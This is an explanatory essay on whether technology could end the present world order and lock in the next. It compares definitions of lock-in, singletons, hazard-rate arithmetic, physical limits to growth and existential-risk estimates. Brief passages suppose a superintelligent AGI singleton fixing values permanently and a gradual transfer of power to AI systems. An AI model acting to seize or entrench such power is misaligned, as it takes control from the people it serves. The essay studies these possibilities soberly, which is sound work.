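# Civilisational lock-in and phase shifts: whether technology could end the present world order and fix the next one in place

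## The question and the terms it needs

In the study of humanity's long-term future, a lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some important feature of the world. A phase shift is a rapid, self-reinforcing and hard-to-reverse change from one world order to another. The question here is whether some new technology could break up the present world order, and whether technology could then hold the next one in place for thousands of years or longer.

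That question rests on four claims that seem at first to conflict: the present order cannot last, it is hard to change, a large enough shock might still overturn it, and the order that follows might be permanent. A sceptic will ask why the next order should last when no earlier one has, or why an order that is so hard to change should end at all.

A timber house shows how all four can be true. It withstands every ordinary winter, it won't last a thousand years, it can burn down in a night, and the owner may rebuild in stone. But each of these statements needs its own evidence. The fact that timber rots is no reason to expect a fire, and neither rot nor fire determines what the owner will build with next. The same is true of world orders. Even if current ways of producing food and energy must end, that could take three centuries or three years. Even if a shock could topple today's institutions,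 their successors might not last any longer. Every past order has ended, which is evidence that the next one will too, so anyone who believes in lasting lock-in has to explain what would be different about it.

### What counts as the present order

A civilisational configuration is the set of main features of a world order: who holds power, which institutions and values prevail, and how production works. The status quo is today's configuration, with its many competing states, mortal human decision-makers, industrial technology and growth of a few percent a year.

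*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) concedes that "status quo" is a fuzzy term. It could mean that the state of the world stays the same, that its trends stay the same, or that its trends keep changing as they do now. World population is rising at a falling rate, so it fits only the third reading. Its growth rules out the first, and the slowdown in that growth rules out the second. The paper settles on a looser rule, under which a future counts as status quo if it would still be broadly recognisable to a present-day observer and brings no radical change in the state of civilisation or its trends.

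Compound growth is a hard case for that rule. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) calculated that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 than when he wrote, and almost fifty times richer by 2100. A single modest-sized country might then own as much as the whole world did in 2009. So an uninterrupted trend can still change the world greatly. Such cases are easier to judge if we consider power as well as wealth. A world fifty times richer would still have much of its present configuration if ageing politicians still ran a couple of hundred rival states.

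### Two typologies of the long run

Baum and colleagues define a trajectory as the path civilisation takes over the whole period in which it could exist, and they describe four classes. In a status quo trajectory, civilisation carries on in broadly its current form. In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events seriously harm civilisation, perhaps causing extinction or leaving survivors who farm but have no industry. In a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs put civilisation on a fundamentally different course. They discuss atomically precise manufacturing, biotechnology that alters human beings, and artificial intelligence as candidates. In an astronomical trajectory, civilisation spreads beyond Earth. The classes can overlap, since a breakthrough might cause a catastrophe or make it possible to reach other stars. They think the status quo probably will not persist,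 although they grant that it may last longer than they expect.

Bostrom, a philosopher who was then at Oxford, had proposed a different classification ten years earlier. He sorts scenarios into four families by how the level of technological capability changes over time: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and recovers in an unending cycle. In a plateau, technology levels off, either about where it is now or somewhat higher, before it has fundamentally altered the human condition. Posthumanity is the state after such an alteration. A world can qualify as posthuman without any change in human biology, since it needs only one change from a list that includes a population above a trillion and a life expectancy above 500 years, or some other change of similar depth.

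| Baum and colleagues | Nearest scenario in Bostrom | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Plateau | A plateau can also lie well above today's technology |
| Catastrophe | Extinction, recurrent collapse | A single collapse with no recovery has no scenario of its own on Bostrom's map |
| Technological transformation | Posthumanity | A transformation can also end in disaster |
| Astronomical | Mostly posthumanity | Bostrom's map has no separate place for the settlement of space |

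The mismatch over collapse reflects a real disagreement about whether humanity could recover. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity would survive without ever being able to rebuild an advanced civilisation. Baum and colleagues are much less confident of recovery. Industry arose only once, in Britain; the Chinese, Greeks, Indians and Romans had advanced farming civilisations and large trading networks but never developed it. The most accessible fossil fuels and metal ores are also gone. But the ruins of cities would be full of refined steel, and water power is fairly easy to tap. Baum and colleagues tentatively give recovery and permanent loss comparable odds once industry is gone, and acknowledge that one historical case cannot support much confidence either way. If they are right, a catastrophe could leave humanity in a farming world for good, which would be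 a lock-in with no advanced technology holding it in place.

Neither typology sorts futures by who rules. A world dictatorship could exist during a plateau, and Bostrom suggests that a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance is one way a plateau could last. The dictatorship could also rule a posthuman world or spread across the galaxy. Institutions can also outlive a change in the human condition. Bostrom's example is Francis Fukuyama's thesis that liberal democracy is the final form of government, which could be true even if voters were no longer recognisably human. A forecast of which scenario comes about therefore doesn't tell us which values or institutions will prevail in it, and the idea of a configuration covers both.

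### Feedback

Recurrent collapse is an odd scenario because something would have to bring civilisation down each time it rises, without ever killing everyone or letting a lucky civilisation escape. Bostrom says that this would take a "carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism", and he doubts that one could hold for ever. Such a mechanism works by negative feedback, in which a change sets off effects that work against it. For example, when a room cools, a thermostat turns on the heating, which warms the room again.

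In positive feedback, a change has effects that enlarge it. When a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, a faint hum goes round the circuit, getting louder each time until it becomes a howl. "Positive" here does not mean that the result is good. Negative feedback helps to explain why a configuration resists change, while positive feedback helps to explain why a change that passes some threshold might continue until it produces a new configuration.

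Positive feedback does not guarantee a runaway, however. The best-known example of such feedback in this field is the intelligence explosion that the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, in which machines that surpass human designers design still better machines. Bostrom gives the standard objection that engineers make the easiest improvements first, so each further step takes more ability than the last. The process takes off only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of improving it. Even then, it has to continue long enough to transform the world.

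### The machines, the single authority and the end of invention

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. This is a high standard because the AI must match whoever is best placed to do each job, not just an average worker. A hospital could replace both its radiologist and its payroll clerk with AGI without lowering quality or raising costs.

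Whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce that person's mind. Laptops already run old console games on the same principle, by imitating the console's hardware closely enough. Bostrom, who calls the procedure uploading, describes three steps. A machine scans a preserved brain in fine slices. Software reconstructs the network of neurons from the images and combines it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. A powerful computer then runs the result. With better scanners and faster computers, engineers need less neuroscience, because they can copy details without understanding their purpose. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. If it worked, copying a skilled worker might take minutes or hours, and a ruler with backup copies would not have to die of old age.

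The status quo also depends on there being many states, and a singleton would end that. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within its reach.

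A singleton is like an apartment block with one landlord, who can immediately settle a quarrel over drains that separate owners might carry on for years. Its main attraction is that it could prevent arms races and other failures of coordination. But if the landlord lets the roof rot, every flat gets wet. Bostrom points out that several processes limit that sort of damage among rival states. A state with a ruinous economic system falls behind its competitors, who may invade. Some of its people leave, foreign technology spreads into it, and the example of richer societies encourages reform or revolution. A bad singleton would lack this negative feedback, and its people, unlike tenants, would have nowhere else to go. In a shorter chapter also titled *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom adds that new technologies for surveillance and law enforcement might make a singleton immune to internal revolt.

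Bostrom concludes from this that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", and he thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form. It would be stable only if its security technology were good enough to stop any internal challenge from emerging. But he also says that wide use of cryptography could make a centralised singleton harder to establish. A well-designed singleton could also choose to keep a variety of societies inside its borders, which would restore some of the lost correction.

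Technological maturity is the hypothetical point at which nearly all important technologies have been developed. A single technology can also mature. The ordinary hammer has so little left to improve that a carpenter from a century ago could pick up a new one and start work. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture gives a reason to expect maturity across technology as a whole. It holds that if research and development do not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Neglecting a line of research would only delay the result, since general progress would make that research easier until a small effort was enough. The conjecture could fail if some possible technology stayed out of reach however long people worked on it, or if some capability depended on a technology that nobody ever happened to build.

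Technological maturity matters for lock-in because inventions have upset settled orders before, as farming and industry did, and few such surprises would be left at maturity. That would remove one source of change, but who holds power by then could still depend on the order in which the technologies arrived, the laws in force at the time, and chance.

### Hazard rates

How long something lasts depends on its hazard rate, the chance per year or per century that it will end, given that it has not ended yet. If the hazard is a constant *r* per period, the chance of surviving *n* periods is (1 − *r*)^*n*. A world order with a 1% chance of ending in any given year therefore has a 37% chance of surviving a century (0.99^100) and roughly one chance in 23,000 of surviving a millennium (0.99^1000). Such an order would be hard to change in any given year, yet almost certain to end within a millennium.

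If the hazard *r* is constant, the average wait for the event is 1/*r*. Bostrom notes that a person who kept the mortality of a 20-year-old for life could expect to live about a thousand years, a hazard of about 0.1% a year. Only about one such person in 22,000 would reach the age of ten thousand. An end to ageing would not by itself make a ruler permanent, because the risk of death from accidents and violence would still accumulate.

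The hazard need not be constant. If it changes, the chance of surviving *n* periods is the product (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…(1 − *r*ₙ), and whether an order can last forever depends on how fast the hazard falls. If the hazard is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that, the order's chance of never ending is about 98%. If the hazard falls more slowly, from 1/100 to 1/101 to 1/102 and so on, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is 99/(99 + *n*), which drops to one half after 9,900 years and keeps falling towards zero. Bostrom uses the same reasoning against recurrent collapse: unless the chance of a breakout shrinks towards zero quickly enough, the cycle is certain to break eventually. The hazard has to keep falling only if the lock-in is to last forever. A constant hazard of one in ten million per year would still leave a 90% chance of surviving a million years.

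## What lock-in means

Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" in different senses. A world order with a low hazard rate can last a million years, but not all of them use the term to mean lasting a long time. Some mean a state that nobody can leave, some mean a ruler whose values never change, and some mean a moment after which the future is much less open. A world dictatorship that loyal machines preserved for ever would be lock-in in every sense. Less clear-cut cases fit some senses but not others, so evidence that lock-in is likely in one sense may be weak evidence that it is likely in another.

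### Four definitions

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Ord (2020) defines lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". He studies existential catastrophes, disasters that destroy humanity's long-term potential, and sorts them by what they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form.

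*Value lock-in notes* (Riedel, 2021) builds on Bostrom's idea of a singleton. If the singleton is an AGI whose values do not change, those values are locked in. The lock-in is global if it covers all life that originated on Earth.

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses "lock-in" to mean that key things about society stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. His examples include who is in power and which religions and ideologies dominate. He calls the opposite "dynamism", in which such things change over decades, centuries or millennia.

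*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022; Forethought edition, 2023) gives the broadest definition of lock-in. Under this definition, a feature of the world locks in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, when far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial chance.

They avoid Ord's definition because it depends on what some person or group is able to do, and it is often hard to say whose abilities should count. For example, a machine that guards a constitution might have the legal power to amend any clause but be designed never to want to. Whether the constitution is "almost impossible to change" then depends on whether the machine's unused power counts as a real option. We can avoid that puzzle by asking how likely an amendment is.

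### Uncertainty in numbers

A definition of lock-in based on uncertainty must specify whose uncertainty counts. If it were the general public's, a leaked document could cause a lock-in merely by revealing what insiders had already settled. Finnveden and colleagues instead imagine a very well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course, but who still treats the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. We may be unsure what this observer would conclude, so calling an institution 50% likely to be very stable means giving even odds that the observer would expect it to last for a very long time.

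Suppose four arrangements could prevail in the long run: a federation of democracies, a dictatorship, rule by machines, and no common government. If an observer gives each a 25% chance before a war, and afterwards gives the dictatorship 97% and each of the others 1%, then the war was a lock-in event.

Entropy is one way to measure how much the uncertainty fell. If outcome *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, and 2^*H* is the number of equally likely outcomes that would have the same entropy. In this example, that number falls from 4 to about 1.2. Finnveden and colleagues set no numerical cut-off for how large the fall must be to count as lock-in.

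The dictatorship can be locked in before it exists. If the war made it 97% likely to arise a thousand years later and then endure, the lock-in would date from the war. An outcome that was certain all along never locks in. For example, the expansion of the Sun will end life on Earth in a few billion years, but no event in human history made that certain.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that some lock-ins may happen at no sharp point in time, even though the result is just as stable. The dictatorship's chances might climb from 25% to 40%, then 65%, then 97% over three centuries, as its rulers gained a little more security in each generation.

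### Hard cases

Six cases show where the definitions disagree. The entries give the most natural reading of each.

| Case | Ord | Riedel | Karnofsky | Finnveden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers who could change course but never will | No, if their own power to change counts | Yes, if they form a singleton | Yes | Yes |
| A permanent cycle of boom and bust | Yes, if nobody can stop it | No | No | Yes |
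| One state wins a contest for hegemony, but its regime keeps changing | No | No | No | Only if few outcomes remain likely |
| Space settlers who can no longer coordinate | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A society that has reflected for centuries and stays open to argument | No | Yes, if it forms a singleton | Yes, if its ideology stays dominant | Yes |
| Extinction | Yes | No | No | Yes |

If lock-in requires that change be almost impossible, the term excludes a council of ageless rulers who could rewrite the constitution at any meeting but never will. It should include them, because their subjects face the same future as people whose rulers have made the constitution impossible to change. Ord probably did not intend this exclusion. His unrecoverable dystopias include one that its misguided inhabitants want, so he too had in mind worlds that last because nobody with power wishes to leave them.

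A definition that requires a ruler or a dominant creed misses other cases. Civilisation might boom for two centuries, collapse for one, and repeat the pattern for ever, with new governments each time. There would be no singleton, and the turnover of rulers looks like dynamism on Karnofsky's definition, although his "such as" leaves some room for other features. Yet the long-run pattern would be settled. Finnveden and colleagues' definition can count this as lock-in if the feature in question is the cycle itself, even though the world's wealth in a particular distant year would remain uncertain.

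Space settlement can lock in disunity. Finnveden and colleagues describe many independent groups sending waves of settlers in different directions, until global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. This outcome is not a lock-in in Riedel's sense, because it rules out a singleton, but it closes off every future that needs a common authority, and no later generation could undo it. The settlers' values may stay as varied as ever, so an event can lock in one feature of the future without locking in others.

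Whether extinction counts as lock-in also depends on which feature of the world we choose. Human extinction would permanently end humanity but might not permanently end civilisation. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he also gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos if life on Earth ended or high intelligence never evolved again. These are guesses, but if he is even partly right, we can't assume that extinction would lock in an empty world.

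Finnveden and colleagues admit that the reflective society is their hardest case. Its people have argued about ethics for centuries and remain willing to change their minds, but they have already considered so much that they probably won't. Like the council of ageless rulers, the society could change course but almost certainly won't. The uncertainty definition counts both as locked in, although Ord's counts neither.

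The council would ignore a good argument, whereas the society would change course in response to one. The society's values are stable only because it is unlikely to meet an important argument that it has not already heard. The probability that values will last does not capture this difference, so we also have to say which causes could still change them.

### Persistent path-dependence

MacAskill thinks "lock-in" is an awkward term because it suggests a state that society cannot escape. That leaves out cases where rulers could change course but won't, which he regards as among the central ones. One could instead call a state locked in if it will very probably persist, but this definition depends on what counts as persisting. A loose rule would include almost any society, while a strict one would exclude the cycle of boom and bust.

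He prefers to talk about persistent path-dependence. MacAskill developed the concept to answer the objection that the effects of present actions always wash out over a long enough time. An effect has to meet three conditions:

- It is path-dependent, so it could easily have failed to occur if history had gone another way.
- It is extremely persistent, so we should expect it to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long.
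- It predictably changes the expected value of the future, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The condition about value excludes many permanent effects. A late bus today changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, and the consequences never end, but nobody can tell whether they make the far future better or worse. MacAskill would include the extinction of a species, the preservation of information and, potentially, the spread of broad values such as liberalism.

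MacAskill illustrates the concept with a contest between the United States and China, in which one becomes dominant after the creation of superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend. The winner's system of government might then change so much over the centuries that no regime persists. He still thinks the result of the contest could affect how good we should expect the far future to be.

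A contest can have large path-dependent effects without locking in the outcome. Suppose states A and B are equally likely to win, and the four possible long-run outcomes are worth 100, 70, 40 and 10. If A wins, their chances are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If B wins, the order is reversed. Before the contest, each outcome has a 25% chance and the expected value is 55. It rises to 70 if A wins and falls to 40 if B wins. But all four outcomes remain possible either way, and by the entropy measure, the equivalent number of equally likely outcomes falls only from 4 to 3.6.

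Suppose, conversely, that two religions would make equally good worlds, and a coin toss decides which one will rule for ever. The toss removes nearly all uncertainty about which religion will dominate, but it doesn't change the expected value of the future. MacAskill calls the definition by Finnveden and colleagues the best he knows, and says that lock-in in their sense is basically a large amount of predictable path-dependence. That is true of most cases that worry people, but because he includes a condition about value and they do not, an event can meet one definition without meeting the other.

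It is also unclear whether the reflective society's final values would depend on the path it took. If every society that reflected for long enough would reach the same conclusions, the path would affect only whether a society got the chance to reflect. If careful people with different starting points would reach different conclusions, the path would also affect a society's final values.

The uncertainty definition is more useful for judging whether technology could hold the next world order in place. It covers dictators, cycles and scattered settlers, and people can apply it without agreeing on which futures are good.

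### What stays fixed, for how long, and against what

The claim that the future is locked in is incomplete unless it specifies, among other things, which feature stays fixed. A constitution that sent every major decision to a popular vote could last for ever while the voters' values changed completely, which would be institutional lock-in. An immortal monarch could convert to a new religion, so the same person would hold power while values changed. A technical standard, such as a unit of length, might also last indefinitely without mattering much to anyone.

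Under defence dominance, when holding territory is much easier than seizing it, borders might stop changing. MacAskill says in a note that this would not by itself constitute lock-in, because ideas can spread without land or power changing hands. He cares more about whether values persist than whether a particular person or regime does, and he includes values that contain a method for revising themselves.

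Finnveden and colleagues define value lock-in separately. Before a global value lock-in, powerful actors might adopt many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They don't have to agree with one another. For example, three rival empires with three different fixed creeds would qualify if powerful actors were unlikely to adopt a fourth.

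This definition does not depend on how the values became fixed. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that MacAskill uses one name for two very different processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and suppresses deviation. In the other, nobody takes over, but competition in a stable universe makes the fittest values the most common.

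Karnofsky uses "full discretionary lock-in" for futures in which governments can fix whatever properties they choose. He uses "predictable competitive dynamics" for outcomes such as a galaxy full of the most hard-working and aggressive competitors, and "true dynamism" for a future that stays unpredictable. The distinctions are useful because the remedies differ. Breaking up a dominant power might prevent a takeover, but it could also intensify the competition that selects the fittest values.

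Writers also use very different time scales. Karnofsky has billions of years in mind, and would still class an order that fell after five thousand years as an example of dynamism. Finnveden and colleagues still count a global value lock-in as lock-in if it eventually ends, as long as it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects the value of the long-run future. MacAskill judges duration relative to a civilisation's lifespan. Five million years would be half the life of a civilisation that lasted ten million years, but only one part in 200,000 of the life of one that lasted a trillion.

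Hanson points out that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so the debate is not about literal permanence. Finnveden and colleagues can accept this, since one of their examples is a value lock-in that lasts for a billion years and ends when humanity's descendants meet another civilisation. Claiming that an order would be permanent requires different evidence from claiming that it would last a billion years, though the difference would hardly matter to anyone living under it.

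Finnveden and colleagues observe that an institution can be stable against some causes of change and not others. Its values might depend only on the decisions of certain people. A republic could be immune to coups and invasions but still let its citizens amend the constitution, while another regime could resist its citizens completely and collapse when a rival invaded. Similarly, a good argument could change the reflective society, although force and fashion could not.

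### The economist's lock-in

Economists used the term "lock-in" decades before anyone applied it to AGI, and they usually mean something weaker by it. *Unlocking “lock-in” and path dependency* (Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues, 2022) reviews lock-in and related ideas across eight fields. It traces the debate in economics to Paul David and Brian Arthur, who argued in the 1980s that an inefficient technology can become an industry standard and persist for a long time. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard. Typists have learned it and manufacturers build it, so a better layout would have to justify the cost of retraining everyone.

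Other fields kept the basic idea but attributed the persistence to different causes. Sociologists describe consumers whose habits or culture keep them behaving wastefully. Political scientists study early institutional decisions that later become too difficult to reverse. In energy research, Gregory Unruh applied the term to society's dependence on fossil fuels, which technology, institutions and social forces together sustain.

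In all these uses, lock-in generally implies that something better is available. Goldstein and colleagues even ask whether lock-in can ever be good. The uncertainty definition doesn't imply this, since a world that had reliably abolished torture would also count as locked in.

Cost is also a much weaker barrier than near-impossibility. Sweden drove on the left until 1967, when the government moved all traffic to the right overnight. The old rule had lasted because no driver could safely abandon it alone, and it ended once a single authority decided to pay for the change. An economist can therefore call a standard locked in even if a determined government could replace it next year. And even if QWERTY lasts another century, we can infer almost nothing from that about how people will write in ten thousand years.

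David warned against reading "lock-in" too literally. He worried that hasty readers would think early events had created the stability, when those events had only led the system into one of several states that were stable for other reasons. The same mistake is easy to make about world orders. A war might decide which power rules the world, but the victory would not explain why that power's rule would last.

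## Whether the present order can last

People who call the present order unsustainable may mean that it cannot last for ever, that it will end within centuries, or that it will end within decades. Evidence that it must end eventually does little to show that it will end soon. For example, a coal mine must close one day because its seam is finite, but that doesn't establish whether it will close this year.

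It also matters which part of the order would end, since the world could lose one of its main features and keep the rest.

Hardly anyone thinks the status quo can last for ever. Baum and colleagues base their doubts mainly on astronomical processes, which are too slow to give any reason to expect it to end in the next thousand years.

### Growth and the supply of atoms

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, supposes that the world economy grows by 2% a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. He chose 2% as a guess at growth in the richest economies. The world as a whole has grown faster, because poorer countries have been catching up. After 8,200 years the economy would have grown by a factor of

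1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70.

The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms. Karnofsky gets that figure by taking a high estimate of the galaxy's mass and treating all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element. Nobody could bring in more atoms from outside, because even light could not leave the galaxy in time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's.

Errors in these inputs make little difference. If the galaxy held a billion times as many atoms, the economy would catch up in about another 1,050 years. If growth were only 1% a year, it would reach the same size in about 16,000 years, which is not much longer than people have been farming.

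The physicist Murphy makes a similar calculation for energy in *Limits to economic growth*. The calculation starts from the 18 terawatts that the world now uses and assumes growth of 2.3% a year, or a factor of ten per century, which is close to the rate over the past hundred years. After just over 400 years of such growth, humanity would use more power than the Earth receives from the Sun. It would need the Sun's entire output after 1,300 years, and the output of all the stars in the Milky Way 1,100 years after that.

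Heat would stop this growth on Earth long before then. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Murphy estimates the resulting surface temperature as

*T* = [(*F*(1 − α) + *p*₀e^(*rt*)) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33.

Here *T* is in kelvin, *F* is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), α is the share the Earth reflects (about 0.29), and σ is the physical constant that relates temperature to radiation. The term *p*₀ is civilisation's waste heat in the year 2000, about 0.1 watts per square metre measured on the same basis as the sunlight. This heat grows at rate *r* for *t* years. The 33 degrees are a rough allowance for the greenhouse effect.

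Humanity's waste heat is now roughly one ten-thousandth of the heat the Earth absorbs from the Sun. If it grew tenfold every century, it would equal the Sun's contribution in about 400 years, and the oceans would boil soon afterwards. Murphy points out in Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* that fusion power would not help, because it also releases heat.

Murphy expects energy use to stop growing long before any of this could happen, perhaps within decades, as fossil fuels run down. But that forecast depends on how well other sources can replace fossil fuels, which cannot be worked out from thermodynamics. The heat calculation supports the claim that energy use on Earth cannot keep growing at its recent rate for more than about four centuries. Karnofsky's calculation allows for the settlement of the whole galaxy, so it covers more cases but sets a much later limit.

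### Growth without more matter

An economy can grow without using more matter or energy. A better film need not take more electricity to show, and a better drug may contain no more atoms than the one it replaces. Economists call this decoupling, and some has already happened. Murphy finds that the energy used per dollar of world output has fallen by about 1% a year, but output has grown by about 3% a year, so energy use has still risen by about 2% a year.

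The supply of ideas also looks inexhaustible. *Melancholy Hues*, by the economist Naudé (2023), cites Paul Romer's calculation that the hundred or so chemical elements allow more than 94 million ordered recipes of four elements. Recipes of ten elements outnumber the seconds since the Big Bang. However, most recipes are useless, and we cannot tell from their number how valuable the best ones are. Naudé himself concludes that growth cannot continue indefinitely.

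Karnofsky replies to the decoupling objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He accepts that value need not be proportional to matter and that, in principle, one person might have an experience that the market valued at 10^71 times today's annual world output. He then asks how good life would have to become for 2% growth to continue.

If the best second of your life were worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, a year of such seconds would be worth about 3 × 10^7 times annual world output. If every atom in the galaxy were a person living through such a year, the total would be about 3 × 10^77 times today's annual output. The world economy would reach that total in about 9,000 years at 2% annual growth. For that growth to continue for another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to become about 20 billion times better.

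Karnofsky says this does not prove impossibility. But he thinks beings who could live like that would have worked out how to arrange matter to produce what they value. They would then probably approach the limit quickly, instead of improving by 2% a year for thousands of years. In either case, little of the status quo would remain.

His reply is persuasive about the next ten thousand years, but hardly so about the next two hundred. Growth of 2% a year would multiply the economy by about 52 over two centuries, and his argument doesn't rule out getting that much extra value from better medicine, software and education.

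Murphy argues that the limit would come sooner. He imagines that physical production stops growing when it makes up half of the economy, while total output keeps rising tenfold per century. Physical goods would then account for 5% of the economy after a century and 0.5% after two. He finds this absurd, because one person could buy up all the world's food and energy and then raise the price. He expects economic growth to stop well within a century of the end of physical growth.

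This argument is weaker than his thermodynamic one. Farming already accounts for only a few percent of output in rich countries, and nobody has monopolised the food supply. Even if scarcity kept food and energy at a quarter of all spending, people could still spend the other three quarters on better treatments every year. His argument about efficiency is stronger. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of their power into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit, so efficiency gains will run out.

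### Three exits

If growth of a few percent a year has to end, Karnofsky sees three ways it could. In stagnation, growth fades and people argue over how to divide a fixed total. In an explosion, growth speeds up until it hits the physical limits. In a collapse, a catastrophe wipes out humanity or damages civilisation so badly that it never regains today's growth rate.

Explosive economic growth would be short-lived, because an economy that doubled every year would reach the limits set by the number of atoms in the galaxy within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would do so within 20. Karnofsky thinks advanced AI or digital copies of people could drive such growth. He doubts that stagnation is the most likely outcome, because growth has accelerated over the long run of history. The researcher David Roodman fitted a curve to that history and extended it, which gave infinite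 growth this century. Karnofsky takes this to mean the fastest growth possible until the economy reaches its limits, and he acknowledges an open debate about whether the curve has the right shape.

A past failure gives reason for caution about such curves. Naudé recalls that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population and found that it would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The United Nations now estimates world population at 8.3 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. The extrapolation failed because population growth slowed. That slowdown also weakens the case for an economic explosion, since one explanation of past acceleration is that more people had more ideas, which then supported still more people. For growth to accelerate again, something would have to replace the additional people as a source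 of ideas.

Two of the three exits, explosion and collapse, would end the whole status quo. The third, stagnation, would end growth but might leave rival states and ageing politicians in charge. Murphy expects the end of growth to force radical change on the whole financial and political system, because bank loans, pensions and welfare programmes are all based on the assumption that the future will be richer. Japan is a partial counterexample. Its economy has grown by less than 1% a year on average since the early 1990s, yet it has kept its postwar constitution. But Japan could sell to a world that was still growing, so its experience may not show how states would cope if growth stopped everywhere.

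### Adding up catastrophic risk

In *The Precipice*, Ord put humanity's chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. People often misreport this as the chance of extinction. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) explains that the total also covers the chance of an unrecoverable dystopia, along with engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks. Ord put the risk from AI alone at one in ten. He still gives a total of roughly one in six in a later interview, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*.

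If the hazard stayed at one in six per century, the chance of getting through ten centuries without such a catastrophe would be

(5/6)^10 ≈ 16%.

The chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe for a hundred centuries would be about one in 80 million. The present order would be even less likely to last that long, because a world government or a temporary collapse could end it without being an existential catastrophe. On these assumptions, the present order will very probably end within centuries.

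Ord's figure is one person's judgement about one century, however, and there is little reason to treat it as a constant rate. Most of it comes from AI, and humanity may have to get through the arrival of advanced AI only once. If AI risk is independent of the other risks, the others total about 7.4% per century. If humanity faced the AI risk once and the others every century, it would have a 42% chance of getting through ten centuries. The split between AI and other risks is also uncertain. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds it unclear whether his AI figure includes a gradual transfer of power to AI systems, or people deliberately misusing them.

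Many who think the present risk is high also expect it to fall later. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous period the "time of perils". On this view, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, and will be much safer if it survives long enough to learn. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of getting through ten centuries would be 16%, but it would be 69% if the risk fell to one in 10,000 per century after the first two.

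In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that people have given too little reason to expect such a fall in existential risk, which would have to come soon and be very steep. People often suggest that settlers on other planets would survive a disaster on Earth, but they might not be safe from a hostile AI, and self-sufficient settlements may be a long way off.

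Thorstad mainly addresses the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth *v* and that the risk per century is always *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 5*v* if the risk is one in six. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise it to *v*/*r*, or 6*v*. The gain is only one century's value, because the same risk returns in the next century. Anyone who believes that the risk is high and that reducing it is worth vastly more than this must therefore assume that the risk will later fall.

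This dispute is about whether humanity will survive. Even if the present is a time of perils, after which the risk will fall, that gives little reason to expect the present order to last. The risk might fall because people settled space, because a world authority became strong enough to stop every dangerous project, or because AI guarded against all other dangers, but any of these would make the world very different from today's. If today's rival states stayed in place and destructive weapons became cheaper, the risk might rise instead. Someone who expects the present order to last for a thousand years would do better to argue that one in six is far too high an estimate of the risk.

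### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth*, a report from 1972, makes a case that the present order will last only decades. It used a computer model in which population, farming, industry, non-renewable resources and pollution affect one another. According to Murphy, the main result was that the modelled civilisation collapsed before 2100 under most sets of assumptions, often around the middle of this century. Growth still ended in runs that doubled the estimated resources and added better technology, aggressive recycling and strict pollution controls. The runs avoided collapse only if, from 1975, governments capped industrial output and brought births down to the level of deaths.

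The collapse happens because negative feedback arrives late. Pollution may take decades to damage health and harvests, and a large generation goes on consuming for a lifetime. By the time the damage restrains industry and population, both already exceed what the planet can support, so they fall instead of levelling off.

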